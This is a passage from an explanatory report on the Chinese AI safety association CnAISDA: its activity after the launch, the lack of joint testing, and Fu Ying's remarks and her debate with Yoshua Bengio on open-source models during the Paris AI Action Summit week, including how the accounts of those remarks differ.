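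CnAISDA organised a closed-door evening in Shanghai on 18 July 2026 that came closer to the technical proposals of point five. A researcher from the Shanghai laboratory presented a model for grading how mature an organisation's safety work is, and Xu Wei of Tsinghua spoke about safety benchmarks. Participants discussed whether countries could recognise each other's standards. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University reports no agreed threshold, red line or joint test from the evening. Participants could have reached an unannounced agreement, although the organisers would have had good reason to publicise one.

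This is CnAISDA's latest dated activity on the public record. As of early December 2026, no published account shows that the association has set a warning threshold, agreed a red line or tested a model with a foreign institute.

### Joint testing and help for other countries

CnAISDA is not solely responsible for the lack of joint testing. Shortly before the launch, DigiChina described China's part in the safety institutes' joint exercises as uncertain. In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of CnAISDA's eight members, on its Entity List, which restricts trade with listed organisations. The listing does not forbid scientific contact, but Elmgren and colleagues expect it to discourage American partners.

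Members have had some technical exchanges on their own. The Beijing Academy worked with Singapore on attacking models to find weaknesses, and the Shanghai laboratory used the British institute's Inspect software in its evaluations. CAICT runs a separate programme, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for a first batch of tests that year. None of this was joint testing under the association's name.

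The Chinese government took up several similar ideas. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), released on the same day as CnAISDA's plenary, includes shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise and a framework for sharing information about threats. Concordia AI noted that the government had not publicly named a body to carry out the plan. A year later, 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai, and Graylin and colleagues report that Xi Jinping announced 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. The training offer resembles point six, but it is a government programme, and there is no evidence that the Paris document led to it.

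CnAISDA is also absent from some accounts where one might expect it. I-AIIG (2026) describes the Chinese delegation at India's AI summit in February 2026, including a researcher who attended a side event on frontier safety, but does not name the association. I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) covers a forum that the institute held on the day of the closed-door evening, and does not name it either. Speakers at the forum launched an index of AI capacity covering 92 countries and a framework for the safety of AI agents, both relevant to the last two points of the initiative.

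In his speech at the 2026 conference, Xi called for "early warning and emergency response systems" and for measures to prevent loss of control. His wording is closer to the Chinese version of point three than to the English, since he also mentioned warnings but not thresholds. That autumn, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* (2026) covered a new version of the AI safety framework from TC260, the standards committee, and a warning from China's AI regulator about loss of control. By then, government bodies with the power to write rules were addressing the risks that CnAISDA had named in Paris.

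## What Fu Ying and other Chinese figures said elsewhere in Paris

Fu Ying probably did more than any of the recorded launch speakers to make CnAISDA known abroad. She announced it at a forum in Paris shortly before its launch event. On 12 February, Hong Kong's South China Morning Post published her article *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025), which describes CnAISDA as equivalent to other countries' AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues call her the association's "public champion", although its website did not mention her. She is a former vice minister and a former ambassador to Britain. She now leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security.

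Fu Ying's recorded remarks come from "Governing in the Age of AI", a side event that the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), the former British prime minister's policy organisation, held during the summit week. According to *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), an English summary from her centre, Tsinghua CISS, she joined a panel on the science of AI safety with Yoshua Bengio and Alondra Nelson, a Princeton-based scholar who had advised the Biden administration on AI. She then spoke at a closed dinner.

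Fu probably did not speak at the launch. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University named the distinguished guests in its report on the launch but did not list her, and it would very likely have mentioned a former vice minister who had spoken. She may have been in the audience on 11 February, as she was still meeting journalists the next day. The two events are easy to confuse because both were side events of the same summit and Fu talked about the association at this forum.

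### The date of the panel

The remarks were probably made on 9 February, the day before the summit opened. A note at the end of Fu's article gives that date, and the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* places the discussion ahead of the summit. Tsinghua CISS dates the remarks to Monday 10 February. Two news reports also give Monday: Zhao's *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*, in the South China Morning Post, and *Ex-Chinese diplomat* (2025), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

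The best evidence for the earlier date is *Minister Josephine Teo's Remarks at TBI panel on Global Leadership* (Teo, 2025). Singapore's digital minister was speaking on another TBI panel, which her ministry dates to 9 February, and referred to what Singapore would show "tomorrow at the summit". *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem* (McDermid, 2025) places her talk at TBI's meeting and dinner on "Governing in the Age of AI", the forum that Fu's centre names.

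The sources for 10 February are also not fully independent. The Xinhua report and the Tsinghua CISS summary share whole sentences, so both probably draw on one prepared text. Monday may be only the day reporters received it. Fu's centre compiled the summary from what she said during the summit, so she could also have repeated some of the remarks on Monday.

### Why China chose a network

When asked why China had no AI safety institute, Fu replied that it had set up an equivalent with government support. She said many Chinese ministries, research bodies and companies were already working on AI safety, and a network allowed all of them to take part and share what they knew. In the BBC's account, she said more playfully that there were already lots of institutes and that the chosen name stressed collaboration. Her explanation is compatible with the political advantage that Singer and colleagues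 see in a network, though she put it in terms of openness.

In the BBC's report she calls the body "The AI Development and Safety Network", with development first, as in the Chinese name, but her article and her centre's English summary put safety first. If the BBC quoted her accurately, she used the order supposedly meant for a domestic audience when speaking to a foreign one, which is another reason to doubt that the word order follows a deliberate plan.

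### Three levels of risk

Fu divided Chinese concerns about AI into levels. On the level of applications, she said that AI was spreading quickly through finance, city management, health care and scientific research, and had brought risks, which she did not name. She spent most of her answer on the response, saying that the government had drawn on its experience of regulating the internet and that new companies had begun to specialise in AI safety.

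Fu Ying was franker in remarks the BBC reported, saying "The Chinese move faster [than the west] but it's full of problems" and that "risky stuff occurs" when development is rapid. Neither remark is in her centre's summary or her article.

Fu also discussed future risks from the technology's own development, including those of AGI. She again mostly listed what China had done. It had called for a system to test and grade risks in its 2023 governance initiative, signed the Bletchley Declaration, and led a United Nations resolution on building AI capacity, which more than 140 countries supported in July 2024. She said that China closely followed international discussions of AGI risks, and that its scientists and their foreign peers were "broadly aligned" on safety. Yao made a similar claim about scientific consensus at the launch.

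At this point, her article has "generative AI", meaning systems that produce text or images, instead of "AGI". The change matters because generative AI was already in everyday use, with familiar problems such as deepfakes, whereas much of the debate about AGI is about whether people could control it. Tsinghua CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), the Chinese version of the summary, also has "AGI" and spells it out in Chinese as artificial general intelligence. The newspaper printed an edited text, so an editor may well have misread the abbreviation. Anyone who reads only the article will miss that Fu had raised AGI.

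Fu described geopolitical interference as a third level of concern. She asked her audience to picture two curves for the present decade, one showing technological innovation rising steeply and the other showing relations between China and the United States declining. She said the curves had crossed just when humanity most needed to cooperate. She saw American companies leading in frontier innovation, with enormous capital behind them, and China leading in practical uses, with its factories and huge market. She argued that combining these strengths would be the best path to safe AI, but that many people saw no prospect of this happening. She accused the United States of "poisoning the atmosphere" by trying to block China's technological progress.

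This rift plausibly makes AI less safe, since the two countries can hardly test models together or agree on limits without talking. The argument also suits Chinese diplomacy, because it makes American restrictions look like a safety problem. Singer and colleagues report the American worry that technical cooperation could inadvertently improve China's dual-use (civilian and military) capabilities. Fu does not answer that worry in any of the published accounts.

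### The warning about rival states

Fu made her strongest statement about risk when recalling a 2019 discussion of AI safety in Beijing with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Kissinger said he was concerned and asked for the Chinese view. Fu answered that people could keep AI under control if the United States and China worked together with the rest of humanity. If countries remained at odds and even used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand".

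This warning about loss of control is plainer than any the organisers attribute to a Chinese speaker at the launch. But she gave a political cause, and did not explain how a machine might escape control or which safeguards might fail. Presumably she thought that hostile countries would rush systems into use and keep what they learned about the dangers to themselves, but she did not say so.

Fu Ying sounds more confident that cooperation would work in some versions of her remark than in others. In the English summary, she says "we'll find a way" to control AI, and in Zhao's version the two countries "can always find a way". The most cautious is the Chinese text from Tsinghua CISS, in which humanity only "should have a chance" of doing so. Xinhua changed the meaning more seriously. In its report, the danger is that countries "confront AI on their own", not that they turn AI against each other.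 Xinhua also left out Kissinger and the year, which makes a six-year-old remark look new.

### The exchange with Bengio on open-source models

Bengio had just led the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by 96 experts. Fu thanked him for the "very, very long" document and said that the Chinese translation ran to around 400 pages and she had not finished it. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, shortened her joke to "TL:DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Her centre's account left out the joke but kept her praise. She had found the report's statement that the decisions of societies and governments would determine which path AI takes especially thought-provoking.

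Fu and Bengio disagreed mainly about open-source models, which developers publish for others to download, run and modify. At the time, most Chinese companies favoured this approach, while most of the large American companies kept their technology private. Fu argued that openness makes AI safer because more people can find flaws and fix them sooner. She was more worried that some large companies' models were completely opaque. Bengio objected that criminals could misuse open models.

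Bengio conceded that "from a safety point of view" it was easier to spot problems in DeepSeek than in ChatGPT, and Fu conceded that open source carries risks. Her concession is in her article and her centre's summary but not in the BBC's report, so she may have added it afterwards.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different dangers. Fu was thinking of unintended faults, while Bengio was thinking of people who would use a working model to do harm. Openness also helps less with repairs than Fu suggested, since a developer who finds a flaw after release cannot recall downloaded copies. They would have disagreed more clearly about how dangerous a model must be before its developer should keep it closed, but neither answers that question in the published accounts.

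The Chinese version of CnAISDA's own initiative calls for containing the distribution of dangerous models, which would be very difficult after an open release. Fu's defence of open source is consistent with the initiative only if someone judges how dangerous a model is before its release, a condition she did not mention.

### How the accounts of Fu's remarks differ

The BBC described "heated exchanges", whereas Fu's centre called the discussion lively and, in the Chinese version of its account, serious but humorous. Apart from a short South China Morning Post report, the BBC story is the only detailed account from outside Chinese state media and Fu's own circle, and it is the best source for her tone and unscripted remarks. But it is brief, focuses on a quarrel, and omits her three levels and the conversation with Kissinger.

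The Tsinghua CISS summary gives the fullest account of Fu Ying's argument, but it combines the panel, the dinner and other conversations without marking which words come from which. Her article closely follows the summary but adds that Xi Jinping had told Donald Trump, then president-elect, that their countries had broad room for cooperation. Both texts include her accusation against the United States, while the BBC quotes only her regret that the relationship was "falling in the wrong direction". She may have been blunter at the closed dinner than on stage, or the BBC may have left out the accusation.

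### Other Chinese figures in Paris

The day after the launch, Fu led a group of Chinese scholars who answered questions from Le Figaro and other media. According to China Daily, she said that AI serves the common good and that nobody should use it to promote hegemony. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of her centre, complained that American trade restrictions had cost Chinese companies opportunities in Southeast Asia. Wu Shicun, a specialist on the South China Sea, came closest to discussing safety. He compared AI governance to the traffic rules that followed the invention of the car, and said countries should address potential risks together. The published extracts are mostly about foreign policy and trade, and none of the scholars mentions loss of control in them.

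Zeng Yi spoke to CGTN in the ap Dafydd film that also shows Xue Lan. His institute belongs to CnAISDA, but nothing in the film indicates that he attended the launch. He said that many companies now "choose not to talk about ethics and safety", which he thought was completely wrong. He also said that safety does not hold development back and that people can build very powerful AI while keeping it "really safe". He called this "scientifically solid".

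That sounds more confident than the Venice statement on uncontrolled AI that Yao had signed five months earlier. But Singer and colleagues note that Zeng has warned the UN Security Council about possible extinction from advanced AI. He also signed a 2023 statement that put this risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In Paris he was probably answering companies that think safety slows development, not claiming that anyone had solved the technical problem.

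Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, Xi's special representative, gave the official Chinese statement at the main summit on 10 February. Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025) reports him saying that China was willing to work with others to promote development, "safeguard security" and share the achievements of AI. He also called for better global governance, but in Xinhua's account he did not name a particular risk or mention CnAISDA.

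No known account places the computer scientist Zhang Ya-Qin in Paris that week. He would have been a natural guest at the launch, since the South China Morning Post identifies him as dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, and he is listed in Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Academic Members*, the staff page of the institute that co-organised the event. The organisers do not name him as a speaker or distinguished guest. This does not quite prove that he was absent, because the published list of speakers may be incomplete.

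Zhang's documented connection to that week's discussions is Bengio's report. Singer and colleagues list him as a senior adviser to the report and Zeng as a member of its expert advisory panel. The British government published the report on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before Fu joked about its length.
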